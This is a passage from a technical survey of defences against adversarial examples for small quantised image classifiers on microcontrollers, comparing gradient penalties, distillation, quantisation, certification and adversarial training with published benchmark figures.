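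The penalty made training take about 1.3 times as long for a small digit classifier and about twice as long for an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10. A developer can also apply it to an already trained model in a second, shorter round of training, as *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization* (2018) describes.

### Why weight decay and defensive distillation fall short

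Weight decay, a standard part of training, adds the sum of the squared weights to the loss. In a linear model, this is the same as the Jacobian penalty, since the entries of J are the weights. In a deep network the two differ, because weight decay can change the weights without changing the Jacobian. For example, if one layer multiplies its input by 4 and the next by 0.25, weight decay pushes both factors towards 1, which leaves the network's output unchanged. Many image networks also use batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's outputs to a standard spread and so cancels any uniform shrinking of the weights before it.

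Weight decay reduces the Jacobian norm somewhat. On a small CIFAR-10 network, Hoffman and colleagues measured an average ‖J‖ of 115 with no regularisation, 29 with weight decay and 4 with the Jacobian penalty. Clean accuracy was 76.8%, 77.8% and 75.4%, respectively.

Defensive distillation shrinks the loss gradient without making the model less sensitive. The developer trains one network and then trains a second to reproduce its probabilities, dividing the scores in both by a "temperature" such as 100 before the softmax. The device uses a temperature of 1, so the scores that enter the softmax are about 100 times larger than in training. The effect is like that of the doubled weights in the table, but much larger. When a score gap of 3 becomes 300, the gradient rounds to zero, as in the gradient masking that Croce and Hein described, but the decision boundary does not move.

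At first, distillation appeared to cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%. In *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, Papernot and McDaniel (2016) reported that it also stopped FGSM. In the same month, in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) scaled the scores back down, made two other small changes to a standard attack, and produced their chosen wrong label on 96.4% of MNIST images. Their stronger attacks in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), which include C&W, succeeded every time, and high-confidence adversarial examples transferred from another model also broke the defence. Hoffman and colleagues similarly found that a network distilled at a temperature of 100 looked robust when they attacked it at 1 but was fragile when they attacked it at 100.

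### A flat slope next to a cliff

A genuinely small gradient at the image can still be misleading. Most small vision networks use ReLU, a step that replaces negative values with zero, so their scores consist of straight pieces joined at sharp corners. Suppose that the correct class leads by

m(x) = 1 − 100 · max(0, x − 0.01)

The slope is exactly zero at x = 0, so PGD started there would have no slope to follow. Beyond x = 0.01 the lead falls steeply, reaching zero at x = 0.02 and −1.14 at x = 8/255, so an attacker with the usual budget succeeds.

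Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, turn this into a condition. For an L∞ budget, an image is safe if

m(x) > ε · ‖∇m(x)‖₁ + ω(ε)

where ω(ε) is the largest error that the straight-line approximation can make within the budget. In the two-input model ω is zero, which is why the slope gives the exact distance to the boundary. In the cliff example it is 2.14, more than twice the lead. Nobody can compute ω exactly for a realistic network. Finlay and Oberman estimate it from samples, so their bounds are not guarantees.

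The loss is measured at the image and again after a small step in the direction of the gradient, and the difference is penalised. This is faster than differentiating the gradient. The difference also includes some of the loss's curvature near the image, so penalising it indirectly reduces ω.

### Gradient penalties under attack

Finlay and Oberman trained a 34-layer ReLU network on CIFAR-10 and attacked 1,000 images with PGD, C&W, the Boundary Attack and LogBarrier, which does not rely on local slopes alone. For each image they kept the result of the most successful attack. The table compares the penalty with adversarial training, using accuracies converted from their error rates.

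| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust, 2/255 | Robust, 8/255 | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.6 | 29.2 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| Gradient penalty, λ = 0.1 | 93.6 | 75.1 | 29.6 | 5.2 |
| Gradient penalty, λ = 1 | 91.0 | 81.5 | 41.3 | 5.2 |
| Adversarial, 2/255 | 93.8 | 83.2 | 46.1 | 10.8 |
| Adversarial, 8/255 | 83.7 | 77.1 | 54.0 | 12.1 |

The penalty made the model more robust rather than simply masking its gradients, which the Boundary Attack would have revealed because it doesn't use gradients. But adversarial training at 2/255 gave higher accuracy than the stronger penalty in every column. The penalty's advantage was that training took half as long, which matters less for a 96 KB model than for a large one.

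Hoffman and colleagues report that their Jacobian penalty can typically double the size of the perturbation an attacker needs, with little loss of clean accuracy. The penalty also outperformed adversarial training on MNIST, but they used a weak form of adversarial training, single-step FGSM with a budget of at most 0.01. They ran PGD and C&W attacks directly on the models and did not test surrogate or score-based attacks.

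The best evidence for a gradient penalty comes from much larger models. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) used one to train a Swin Transformer, a large image network, on ImageNet. Under AutoAttack at 4/255, the network was 51.6% accurate, compared with 56.1% for adversarial training. Training with the penalty used about 60% as much computation as adversarial training.

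That result depended on smooth activation functions. A ResNet-50 with ReLU trained with the penalty reached only 16.9% clean accuracy and 6.8% robust accuracy. Replacing ReLU with GELU, a similar function without the sharp corner, raised these figures to 60.3% and 30.0%. Adversarial training worked about equally well with both. The penalty can work with ReLU, as it did in Finlay and Oberman's network, but a developer should expect to tune it carefully. An int-8 processor can look up any activation function in a 256-byte table, so switching to a smooth one should add little computation unless the accelerator supports only ReLU.

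None of these three papers reports robust accuracy for an int-8 model, so the gains on a microcontroller are still a guess.

### How changes grow from layer to layer

A layer's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. If layer i has the constant Lᵢ, a network of n layers has a constant of at most

L₁ × L₂ × … × Lₙ

Ten layers that can each stretch a change by a factor of up to 1.5 can together stretch it by up to 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. On CIFAR-10, the largest perturbation that changes each pixel value by at most 8/255 has an L2 length of 1.74, which could grow to about 100 in the model's output scores. If each layer's factor were at most 1, the perturbation could not grow.

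For a linear layer and the L2 norm, the Lipschitz constant is the largest singular value of the weight matrix. The two-input model stretches a change along (1, −1) by a factor of 3 and leaves the length of a change along (1, 1) the same, so its constant is 3.

The product is a worst case, because a perturbation grows by the full amount only if it leaves each layer in exactly the direction that the next layer stretches most. *Lipschitz Certificates for Layered Network Structures Driven by Averaged Activation Operators* (2019) describes bounds of this kind as typically pessimistic. A network with a bound of 58 may therefore be much less sensitive than that, but a bound of 1 still guarantees that the output changes by no more than the input does.

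Prach and Lampert (2022), in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*, rescale each layer's weights so that the layer's Lipschitz constant is at most 1. The developer can store the rescaled weights so that the device does not have to recalculate them.

### Defensive Quantization

Lin, Gan and Han (2019), in *Defensive Quantization*, apply the Lipschitz idea to models with low-precision activations. Rounding an image's pixels provides some defence, but they found that rounding the outputs of inner layers made their models easier to fool. With 5-bit activations, two CIFAR-10 networks kept their clean accuracy, but their accuracy under FGSM was 25 and 9 percentage points lower than that of the full-precision versions. They saw the same trend with adversarial examples transferred from a separately trained network.

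They argue that the perturbation and the rounding error amplify each other. They measured the difference between a layer's outputs for the clean and attacked images, relative to the size of the clean outputs. After the first layer, 3-bit rounding reduced this difference for perturbation budgets up to about 3/255 and increased it above that. A small perturbation in the image grows through the layers until rounding increases it instead of reducing it, and the next layer then amplifies the added error too.

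Rounding can enlarge this difference while leaving the average change the same. In the earlier example, with a 0.02 shift and a rounding step of 0.1, the root-mean-square change, which the L2 norm reflects, rises from 0.02 to 0.045. Rounding probably helped at small budgets because many outputs are at or near zero after a ReLU, well away from a rounding threshold.

Defensive Quantization tries to stop the growth by keeping each layer's constant near 1. It adds a term for every weight matrix W:

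L + (β/2) · Σ ‖WᵀW − I‖²

I is the identity matrix, and β sets the penalty's strength. When WᵀW = I, the layer preserves the length of every input vector. For a layer with a single weight w, the term is (w² − 1)², which is 1.56 at w = 1.5, zero at w = 1 and 0.56 at w = 0.5. Lin and colleagues chose this form because computing every layer's largest singular value during training would take too long.

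The penalty pushes the constant towards 1 but does not guarantee it. In a convolutional layer, Lin and colleagues flatten each filter into one row of W, which ignores the overlap between the image patches the filter covers. A 3 × 3 filter with every weight equal to 1/3 has a length of 1, the penalty's target, yet it triples the values of a uniform image. The penalty also does not cover batch normalisation, which can also amplify changes.

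The table shows the percentage of CIFAR-10 images that a Wide ResNet, a large network, classified correctly at 8/255. The Defensive Quantization (DQ) versions use 1-bit activations. Lin and colleagues computed the transfer-attack examples on a separately trained VGG-16. The adversarial training here uses FGSM with a random first step.

| Training | No attack | FGSM | PGD | FGSM, transferred | PGD, transferred |
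|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.8 | 39 | 1 | 63 | 64 |
| DQ | 95.9 | 53 | 4 | 59 | 50 |
| Adversarial | 91.6 | 52 | 43 | 89 | 91 |
| Adversarial with DQ | 94.0 | 63 | 50 | 91 | 92 |

On its own, Defensive Quantization gained 14 points under FGSM but only 3 under ten-step PGD, a stronger attack. It also made the model more vulnerable to both transfer attacks, which contradicts the paper's statement that the method consistently improves black-box robustness. On house numbers, accuracy under transferred PGD rose only from 58% to 60%.

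Combined with adversarial training, the method added 7 points of accuracy under PGD and 2.4 points of clean accuracy. The 50% figure is probably too high, because Lin and colleagues did not use restarts or a score-based attack, and AutoAttack did not yet exist. The Wide ResNet has about 36 million weights, hundreds of times as many as the MLPerf Tiny classifier. The method reduces the precision of only the activations.

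### Deeply quantised networks for microcontrollers

In *Quantitative Analysis of Deeply Quantized Tiny Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, Zakariyya, Ayaz and colleagues (2025) report a model that fits on a microcontroller and, they argue, gets Jacobian regularisation without extra computation. They trained it with QKeras, a library for low-precision networks, using stochastic ternary quantisation, which limits each weight to one of three values (negative, zero or positive). Training rounds a random share of the weights, favouring those with the smallest rounding error, and gradually increases the share.

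The network has about a million weights. Quantisation cut its estimated flash storage from 4,496 KB to 410 KB, small enough for the 1 MB of flash on the STM32H735 board. The datasets were greyscale versions of CIFAR-10 and a house-number dataset, and a set of spoken commands. The table gives clean accuracy for some of the versions.

| Version | Flash (KB) | CIFAR-10 | House numbers | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
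| Floating point | 4,496 | 75.2 | 74.3 | 90.6 |
| 8-bit | 1,124 | 33.8 | 46.3 | 37.9 |
| Stochastic ternary | 410 | 75.6 | 94.3 | 90.6 |
| Stochastic ternary, distilled | 410 | 80.6 | 94.3 | 88.9 |

The 8-bit results suggest a training problem, because Costa and Pinto's models lost less than one percentage point when converted to int-8. The ternary model's lead over the 8-bit version is therefore weak evidence about the effect of ternary weights.

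The training loss contains no Jacobian penalty. Zakariyya and colleagues argue that QKeras applies one implicitly, because backpropagation computes each layer's Jacobian. But backpropagation uses these Jacobians to calculate weight updates in every network it trains, and using the Jacobians this way does not make them smaller. Their argument would also apply to their floating-point model, which they describe as having no such protection.

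The attack results do not support the claim either. Zakariyya and colleagues tested the models with FGSM, PGD, C&W, Square Attack, the Boundary Attack and ZOO. On CIFAR-10, the undefended MLPerf Tiny ResNet generally did better than the ternary model, with and without attacks. On house numbers, the undistilled ternary model did better under FGSM, PGD and Square Attack but worse under the other three. It compared best on speech.

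Some of the attacks were also weak. In the main comparison, Square Attack had a budget of 0.3 but ran for only 10 iterations, although it normally needs hundreds or thousands. A separate PGD test used budgets up to 32/255, but its seven steps of 2/255 could move a pixel by at most 14/255 from its starting value. The version with the best CIFAR-10 accuracy used defensive distillation at a temperature of 50, which can hide gradients from FGSM and PGD. The study included no surrogate attack and no attack adapted to the rounding or the distillation.

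An earlier paper on the same design, *Improving Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks with Deeply Quantized Neural Networks* (Ayaz, Zakariyya and colleagues, 2023), lists the ternary model's CIFAR-10 accuracy as 80.6% on clean images, 80.8% under FGSM and PGD, 73.6% under Square Attack and 83.8% under the Boundary Attack. Accuracy rose under FGSM, PGD and the Boundary Attack, which should not happen if an attack works. The researchers attacked only 100 CIFAR-10 images, and for FGSM and PGD they limited the total change to 0.6 over the whole image. Spread over 1,024 greyscale pixels with values from 0 to 1, that averages about 0.15 of one 8-bit step per pixel.

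The compression results are more useful. Ternary quantisation shrank a MobileNetV2 from 8,796 KB to 102 KB and lowered its CIFAR-10 accuracy only from 88.6% to 85.2%. Zakariyya and colleagues did not test that model against adversarial attacks.

### Certified bounds

A certificate proves that no perturbation up to a given length can change the label, whatever attack produces it. If the whole network has a Lipschitz constant of 1 in the L2 norm, the device can calculate the certificate from the gap between its two highest scores, as *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* (2023) explains. A perturbation of length r changes this gap by at most √2 · r, so the label is safe for any r below the gap divided by √2. A gap of 0.5, for example, protects the label against perturbations shorter than about 0.35. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points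 out that the certificate needs only one forward pass, which the device runs anyway.

The certified distances are short. On CIFAR-10, *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) reports a network with 81.6% clean accuracy and 70.6% certified accuracy at an L2 distance of 36/255, or 0.14. An attacker can reach that distance by changing each of the 3,072 pixel values by about two-thirds of one 8-bit step. At the usual L∞ limit of 8/255, the best certified accuracy listed in the paper is 35.3%, from methods with clean accuracy of 49% to 52%.

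Small networks trained for certification are less accurate on photographs than on simpler images. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes a certifier whose code is mathematically proven correct. A network with 1,664 hidden neurons, trained for certification, reached 89.1% clean accuracy on small greyscale pictures of clothing, about the same as ordinary networks of its type. A similar network reached only 57.7% on CIFAR-10 photographs, well below the 85% that MLPerf Tiny requires. Stronger certified networks can be very large. *LipNeXt* (2026) lists two earlier ones with 136 million and 236 million weights. Int-8 conversion also adds rounding errors that the simple certificate does not cover, so a developer would have to allow for them before relying on it.

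Randomised smoothing certifies a model by taking a vote over many noisy copies of the image. Unlike the training penalties, it adds a lot of computation at inference. Finlay and Oberman put it at tens of thousands of model runs per image, and even 10,000 runs would take about 50 minutes on the plain microcontroller in the earlier table. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) describes a faster version and tests it on a Jetson Orin Nano and a Raspberry Pi 4, both far more powerful than a microcontroller.

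## Adversarial training of small models

Gradient penalties use the slope at each training image to estimate what an attacker could do. Adversarial training runs an actual attack on every training image, perturbing it to raise the loss, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed version. It beat the gradient penalties in the comparisons above, and Costa and Pinto still call it the state-of-the-art defence. Microcontrollers are limited to small networks, which tend to lose more clean accuracy from adversarial training than large ones and gain less robustness.

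### The min-max objective

Mądry and colleagues write the goal as one optimisation inside another:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ is the weights, δ is the perturbation, and E is the average over images x and their labels y. The inner maximisation is an attack on the current model, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on the images the attack produces.

This objective changes which features a model can use. Suppose a pixel is on average 5/255 brighter in photographs of cats than of dogs. A model trained in the ordinary way can use that difference as weak evidence for "cat". An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can more than reverse it, so adversarial training pushes the pixel's weight towards zero. The model loses some useful evidence, which is one reason clean accuracy falls.

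For a batch of CIFAR-10 images and a budget of 8/255, one training step works like this:

1. The program runs PGD against the current model from a random start. Mądry and colleagues used seven moves of 2/255, each of which takes one forward and one backward pass.
2. It runs the model forwards and backwards once more on the perturbed images, this time to get the slopes for the weights, and updates the weights.
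3. It discards the perturbed images, because the worst perturbation for the updated model may be different.

The weight update treats the perturbation as fixed, although the perturbation depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions by showing that the gradient of the maximum loss equals the gradient of the loss at the perturbation that maximises it. The theorem does not strictly apply here, because ReLU networks are not smooth and seven PGD steps don't find the exact maximum. Mądry and colleagues still found that the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training. They also started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images, and the final losses for each image were close together. One run from a random start therefore seems to approximate the worst case well, at least among the perturbations that gradient attacks can find.

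Each move takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step, so a step with ten moves and one weight update takes about eleven times as long. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, likewise put the usual slowdown at more than tenfold. The device never runs the attack, so inference takes the same time, memory and energy as before.

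Training on single-step FGSM examples would only double the computation. But Mądry and colleagues found that, with large perturbations, networks trained on FGSM examples overfitted to the narrow set it produces and had no robustness against PGD. Taking a random step before FGSM seems to help, since a network that Lin and colleagues trained this way kept 43% accuracy under PGD.

### TRADES and its weight

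Zhang and colleagues split the errors an attacker can cause into two groups. Some images are wrong before any attack, and others are right but lie within ε of the decision boundary. Their method, TRADES, has a separate term for each group. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) gives the usual form of the loss, which for one image is

L(f(x), y) + β · KL( p(x′) ‖ p(x) )

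where p(x) and p(x′) are the model's class probabilities for the clean and perturbed images. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The attack chooses x′ to make it as large as possible.

Suppose a two-class model gives the correct class a probability of 80% on the clean image and 60% on the perturbed one. The clean loss is 0.22 and the divergence between the two predictions is 0.10. With β = 1, the clean loss makes up about two-thirds of the total. With β = 6, the divergence term rises to 0.63, nearly three times the clean loss, so training concentrates on making the two predictions agree.

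Because the divergence and its gradient are both zero at the clean image, the attack starts from that image with a little random noise added. The divergence term needs no labels, so a developer could train with it on unlabelled frames from the product's own camera.

Zhang and colleagues varied β when training an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10. The table shows accuracy on clean images and under 20-step PGD with a budget of 0.031, just under 8/255.

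| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3 | 26.5 |
| 0.4 | 87.9 | 41.5 |
| 1 | 87.0 | 44.7 |
| 3 | 83.8 | 49.7 |
| 5 | 81.7 | 50.6 |

Raising β from 0.1 to 1 increased robust accuracy by 18 points and reduced clean accuracy by 4. Raising it from 3 to 5 increased robust accuracy by 1 point and reduced clean accuracy by 2. On handwritten digits, clean accuracy fell by only a quarter of a point across the whole range of β, so digit results are a poor guide to the loss of clean accuracy on photographs.

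Testing with PGD alone may overstate the robustness of these models. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) examines cases in which models trained with TRADES appear more robust than they are, so developers should also test with AutoAttack.

### Why small networks gain less

An ordinary classifier only has to put each training image on the correct side of its decision boundary, while a robust one has to do the same for a whole box around each image. For CIFAR-10, the box extends 8/255 in both directions along each of the image's 3,072 values. Separating the boxes of different classes generally takes a more complicated boundary, and therefore a larger network.

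Mądry and colleagues tested how network size affects adversarial training on handwritten digits. They started with a network that had two convolutional layers, with 2 and 4 filters, and a layer of 64 units, and repeatedly doubled its size. Small networks trained against PGD classified every image the same way, although ordinary training could make them accurate. The loss on adversarial examples fell as network size increased.

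An example from Zhang and colleagues helps explain the collapse. They divide a line into segments of length ε with alternating labels. A perfect classifier makes no errors on clean inputs, but an attacker can always change its answer by moving a point into the neighbouring segment. No perturbation can change the output of a classifier that always gives the same answer, though it is wrong half the time. If a network is too small to draw a robust boundary, a constant answer may be the best it can do.

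The digit experiment used a harsh perturbation budget of 0.3, and a small model trained with a lower budget will not necessarily collapse. Size still affects accuracy in much larger networks. With β = 1 and the same PGD test, Zhang and colleagues' ResNet-18 reached 87.0% clean and 44.7% robust accuracy, while their WideResNet-34-10, which has about four times as many weights, reached 88.6% and 49.1%.

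Even ResNet-18 has more than 100 times as many weights as the MLPerf Tiny classifier. In a model that small, the clearest problem is the loss of clean accuracy. Costa and Pinto trained the MLPerf Tiny classifier with a perturbation budget of 0.008, or about 2/255, and its floating-point accuracy fell from 88.3% to 82.2%. Finlay and Oberman's 34-layer network lost less than two points at the same budget. The two studies trained their models differently, so this comparison is only a rough guide.

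### Costa and Pinto's int-8 results

Costa and Pinto retrained their float-32 models with ten PGD steps per update and then converted them to int-8. They computed new AutoAttack, C&W and DeepFool examples on the retrained float-32 models and transferred them to the int-8 versions. This test is harder than the one they gave their input filters because the attacks targeted the defended model. The table shows int-8 accuracy with ordinary training and with adversarial training.

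| Attack | CIFAR-10 | Visual Wake Words | Coffee diseases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5 → 81.8 | 91.0 → 78.5 | 97.0 → 96.0 |
| AutoAttack | 9.8 → 73.2 | 2.2 → 81.4 | 9.5 → 76.9 |
| C&W, L∞ | 5.6 → 18.0 | 3.3 → 42.6 | 3.3 → 29.5 |
| DeepFool | 78.4 → 43.4 | 69.9 → 43.6 | 40.6 → 25.9 |

The 73.2% accuracy under AutoAttack overstates robustness and is not comparable with standard benchmark scores, because the attack's budget was again only 0.004, half the training budget and one-eighth of the usual test budget. Defensive distillation, which can hide gradients without moving the decision boundary, scored 65.7% in the same test. On Visual Wake Words, accuracy was higher under attack than without it, which suggests that the two figures come from different test images.

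The C&W attack had no fixed limit on the size of its changes. Its largest change to any pixel value averaged about 0.02, or 5/255, more than twice the training budget. On CIFAR-10, its average L2 change was 0.66 for the adversarially trained model, compared with 0.26 for the model with ordinary training. Adversarial training therefore forced the attacker to make much larger changes, but the attack still left the model with only 18.0% accuracy.

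DeepFool needed larger changes after adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, their average L2 length rose from 0.08 to 0.42. The adversarially trained models seem worse in the DeepFool row because, as Costa and Pinto explain, larger changes are more likely to survive rounding and fool the int-8 model. For attacks of this kind, distance is a better measure of robustness than accuracy.

Adversarial training shows its most convincing gain against the L∞ version of Square Attack, which uses no gradients. With a perturbation limit of 0.015, nearly twice the limit used in training, the attack reduced accuracy to 6.1% for the ordinary float-32 CIFAR-10 model and 66.0% for the adversarially trained one. The int-8 model scored 79.0% when attacked directly, but its coarse output scores hamper this attack, so the float-32 figure is the safer estimate.

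An attacker who sees only labels can still succeed by making larger changes. GeoDA left the int-8 CIFAR-10 model at 13.0% accuracy with either kind of training, but its average L2 change rose from 2.08 to 5.12. Spread evenly over the image, a change of 5.12 is about 24/255 per value, which a person would probably notice.

Costa and Pinto conclude that a defence that works on the float-32 model also works after conversion. Their AutoAttack figures, 69.3% on float-32 and 73.2% on int-8, support this. *AERIAL* (2026) found similar agreement between formats for models that classify brain signals. Accuracy on one int-8 model was 22.6% when it was attacked directly and 22.8% on adversarial examples computed on its floating-point version. On a Jetson Orin Nano, accuracy under PGD was 27.8%, compared with 27.6% in simulation. The board ran some operations in floating point, so results on an integer-only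 microcontroller could differ more from simulation.

The loss of clean accuracy may matter more to a product than any of these gains. Both MLPerf Tiny models fell below the benchmark's minimum accuracy, by 3.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.5 points on Visual Wake Words. The person detector's error rate rose from 9.0% to 21.5%. At one frame per second with no attacker present, the detector would give about 770 wrong answers an hour instead of 320.

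Ensemble adversarial training, a variant that adds adversarial examples from other models, kept clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 85.6%, but accuracy under AutoAttack was only 8.2%. Sinkhorn adversarial training, a variant that uses a different loss, had almost the same results as the standard method on CIFAR-10.

### RobustBench scores and memory

RobustBench, the standard leaderboard for this kind of defence, covers more than 120 models. It ranks CIFAR-10 models by accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 and also accepts results from adaptive attacks. CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness* lists three of RobustBench's top scores, all from WideResNet-70-16 networks: 71.1% for Peng and colleagues, 70.7% for Wang and colleagues, and 66.1% for Gowal and colleagues. The list is incomplete, so the record may be higher than 71.1%.

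Smaller networks score lower. Carlini's *Initial Query* reproduces an older copy of the leaderboard that lists a PreActResNet-18 at 87.4% clean and 58.5% robust accuracy. RobustBench gives 59.5% robust accuracy for Carmon and colleagues' WideResNet-28-10. The table compares these networks with the MLPerf Tiny classifier, using the weight counts of the standard designs.

| Network | Weights | Storage at 8 bits | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
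|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16, Peng and colleagues | 267 million | 267 MB | 71.1 |
| WideResNet-70-16, Gowal and colleagues | 267 million | 267 MB | 66.1 |
| WideResNet-28-10, Carmon and colleagues | 36.5 million | 36.5 MB | 59.5 |
| PreActResNet-18, Gowal and colleagues | 11.2 million | 11.2 MB | 58.5 |
| MLPerf Tiny ResNet | about 0.1 million | 96 KB | – |

Of the four chips in the earlier table, only the Himax, with 16 MB of flash, could store even the PreActResNet-18. That network needs about 560 million multiply-adds per image, which would take the plain microcontroller more than four seconds. A WideResNet-70-16 would take the same chip about five minutes, if it had enough memory.

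The larger of Gowal and colleagues' two networks has 24 times as many weights as the smaller and scores 7.6 points higher. The smaller one, trained with 100 million synthetic images, nearly matches Carmon and colleagues' network, which has three times as many weights. Extra data can therefore make up for some lost size without adding to the device's workload, but these scores don't show how much it would help a network 100 times smaller. The scores are also for floating-point models, not int8 versions.

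### Distilling and pruning a robust model

Instead of training a small network from scratch, a developer can start with a large robust one. In robust distillation, the large network (the teacher) guides the training of a small one (the student). Goldblum and colleagues' version, *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, minimises a loss of roughly this form:

(1 − α) · L(S(x), y) + α · KL( T(x) ‖ S(x′) )

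T and S are the class probabilities from the teacher and the student, and α sets the balance between the two terms. The student must give the same answer on the adversarial image x′ as the teacher gives on the clean one. This differs from defensive distillation, which uses no adversarial examples. The teacher's probabilities may be easier for a small network to learn than hard labels, since they show which images are ambiguous. The developer can make the student as small as they like, but its size limits how complicated a decision boundary it can learn.

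Ordinary pruning often removes the smallest weights, although some of these may matter for robustness. HYDRA, a method from Sehwag and colleagues, instead learns an importance score for each weight. It trains these scores on the adversarial loss while keeping the weights fixed, removes the lowest-scoring weights, and then fine-tunes the rest with adversarial training.

HYDRA sets individual weights to zero, which does not by itself make a model faster or smaller on a microcontroller. Standard routines still multiply by the zeros, and a compact format has to store the positions of the remaining weights. Removing whole filters avoids both problems. Even if storing positions took no memory, a ResNet-18 would have to lose more than 95% of its weights to fit in 512 KB at 8 bits per weight. Neither HYDRA nor robust distillation produces an int8 model, so the model still has to be converted in a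 separate step.

### Adversarial fine-tuning after compression

A faster option is to compress an ordinary model, then briefly fine-tune it with adversarial training. Thorsteinsson, Henriksen and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of the Influence of Adversarial Fine-Tuning*, did this with int-8 quantisation and, separately, with filter pruning. Their full adversarial training ran for 20 epochs (passes through the training images), and their fine-tuning for three. On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning cut adversarial training time from about 118 minutes to 14, or to about 10 if they compressed the model first.

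The table gives clean and robust accuracy for their ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The perturbation budget was 8/255, and the attack appears to have been 20-step PGD.

| Model before fine-tuning | No fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | Adversarial fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, int-8 | 88.2 / 0.1 | 90.8 / 0.0 | 84.2 / 60.0 |
| Adversarially trained, int-8 | 85.6 / 58.1 | 90.8 / 4.0 | 84.3 / 57.2 |
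| Ordinary, pruned | 86.7 / 0.0 | 89.7 / 0.0 | 82.0 / 57.0 |
| Adversarially trained, pruned | 75.0 / 35.3 | 89.3 / 3.3 | 83.2 / 57.1 |

In the ordinary fine-tuning column, a few epochs on clean images cut the robust accuracy of the adversarially trained int-8 model from 58.1% to 4.0%, while clean accuracy rose by five points. A developer who updated a product this way and checked only clean accuracy would think the update had improved the model.

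Quantising the adversarially trained model left it with 58.1% robust accuracy without fine-tuning, which agrees with Costa and Pinto's finding that robustness survives conversion. The pruned version needed fine-tuning to recover similar robustness. The pruning results are hard to apply to a particular chip because Thorsteinsson and colleagues may have removed less of this network than the 80% of filters they chose. A ResNet-18 pruned that heavily would not normally keep 86.7% clean accuracy without retraining.

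Thorsteinsson and colleagues argue that three epochs of fine-tuning come close to full adversarial training. In their larger experiments, which used two of AutoAttack's four attacks, a WideResNet given full adversarial training had 20.0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and a normally trained one that they quantised and fine-tuned had 20.8%. WideResNets on RobustBench reach about 60% or more at the same perturbation budget, so the fine-tuned model matched a weak baseline. Fine-tuning may compare less well with a longer and better-tuned run of adversarial training.

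The experiments ran on a desktop graphics card, with no reported test on a microcontroller. AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks also need usable gradients, so the target was probably a simulation of the int8 model.

### Budgets and perturbation types outside training

Adversarial training protects best against perturbations like those used in training. Mądry and colleagues found that their networks were at least as accurate under attacks with a smaller perturbation limit as under attacks at the training limit. Protection weakened above that limit, and accuracy on handwritten digits dropped sharply just past the training value of 0.3.

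The drop is more gradual on CIFAR-10. In Finlay and Oberman's comparison, training at 2/255 instead of 8/255 lowered accuracy against 8/255 attacks by eight points but raised accuracy on clean images by ten. For a small model whose clean accuracy is already low, training with a small perturbation budget is probably the better choice.

Changing the norm that limits the perturbation also matters. Training with an L∞ budget of 8/255 changes each pixel value by at most 8 steps on the 0–255 scale. An attacker with an L2 budget of 0.5 could change a single value by about 127 steps. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, the same L2 budget changes each value by only 2.3 steps, which the training covers.

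Adversarial training with an L∞ budget raised the accuracy of Costa and Pinto's float-32 CIFAR-10 models by 60 points under the L∞ version of Square Attack, but by only 16 points under the L2 version, from 47.3% to 63.5%. On the int-8 models, accuracy under the L2 version fell from 67.8% to 54.0%. That comparison is unreliable because the average L2 change on the retrained model was 2.23, above the stated limit of 1.

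Mądry and colleagues also reported that their digit network resisted perturbations with an L2 norm of up to 4.5, which is large enough to confuse a person in some cases. They tested this with PGD, so gradient masking could explain part of the result. A developer who expects several types of attack can include them all in training, but this takes longer and requires more capacity, and a small network may not have enough for even one type.

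## Detecting adversarial inputs during inference

Adversarial training reduces a small model's accuracy on clean images. A detector leaves the model unchanged and flags individual frames for which the model's output may be unreliable. When a frame is flagged, a smart lock, for example, can keep the door locked, take another picture or alert someone. Many detectors catch attackers who don't know about them, but attackers who do know have repeatedly evaded them.

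### False alarms at 30 frames a second

A camera running at 30 frames a second processes 2,592,000 frames a day. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a detector raises 2,592 false alarms a day, or one every 33 seconds. If an attacker shows the camera 100 adversarial frames that day and the detector catches them all, fewer than 4% of the day's alarms are real.

| False-positive rate | False alarms a day at 1 frame per second | At 30 frames per second |
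|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8,640 | 259,200 |
| 1% | 864 | 25,920 |
| 0.1% | 86 | 2,592 |
| 0.001% | 0.9 | 26 |

Standard test sets are too small to measure the low false-positive rates a video camera needs. If a detector flags none of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, a developer can be 95% confident only that its false-positive rate is below about 0.03%. At 30 frames per second, that still allows almost 780 false alarms a day. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) recommends reporting the share of attacks caught at a false-positive rate of 1%. That rate is useful for comparing detectors but far too high for continuous video.

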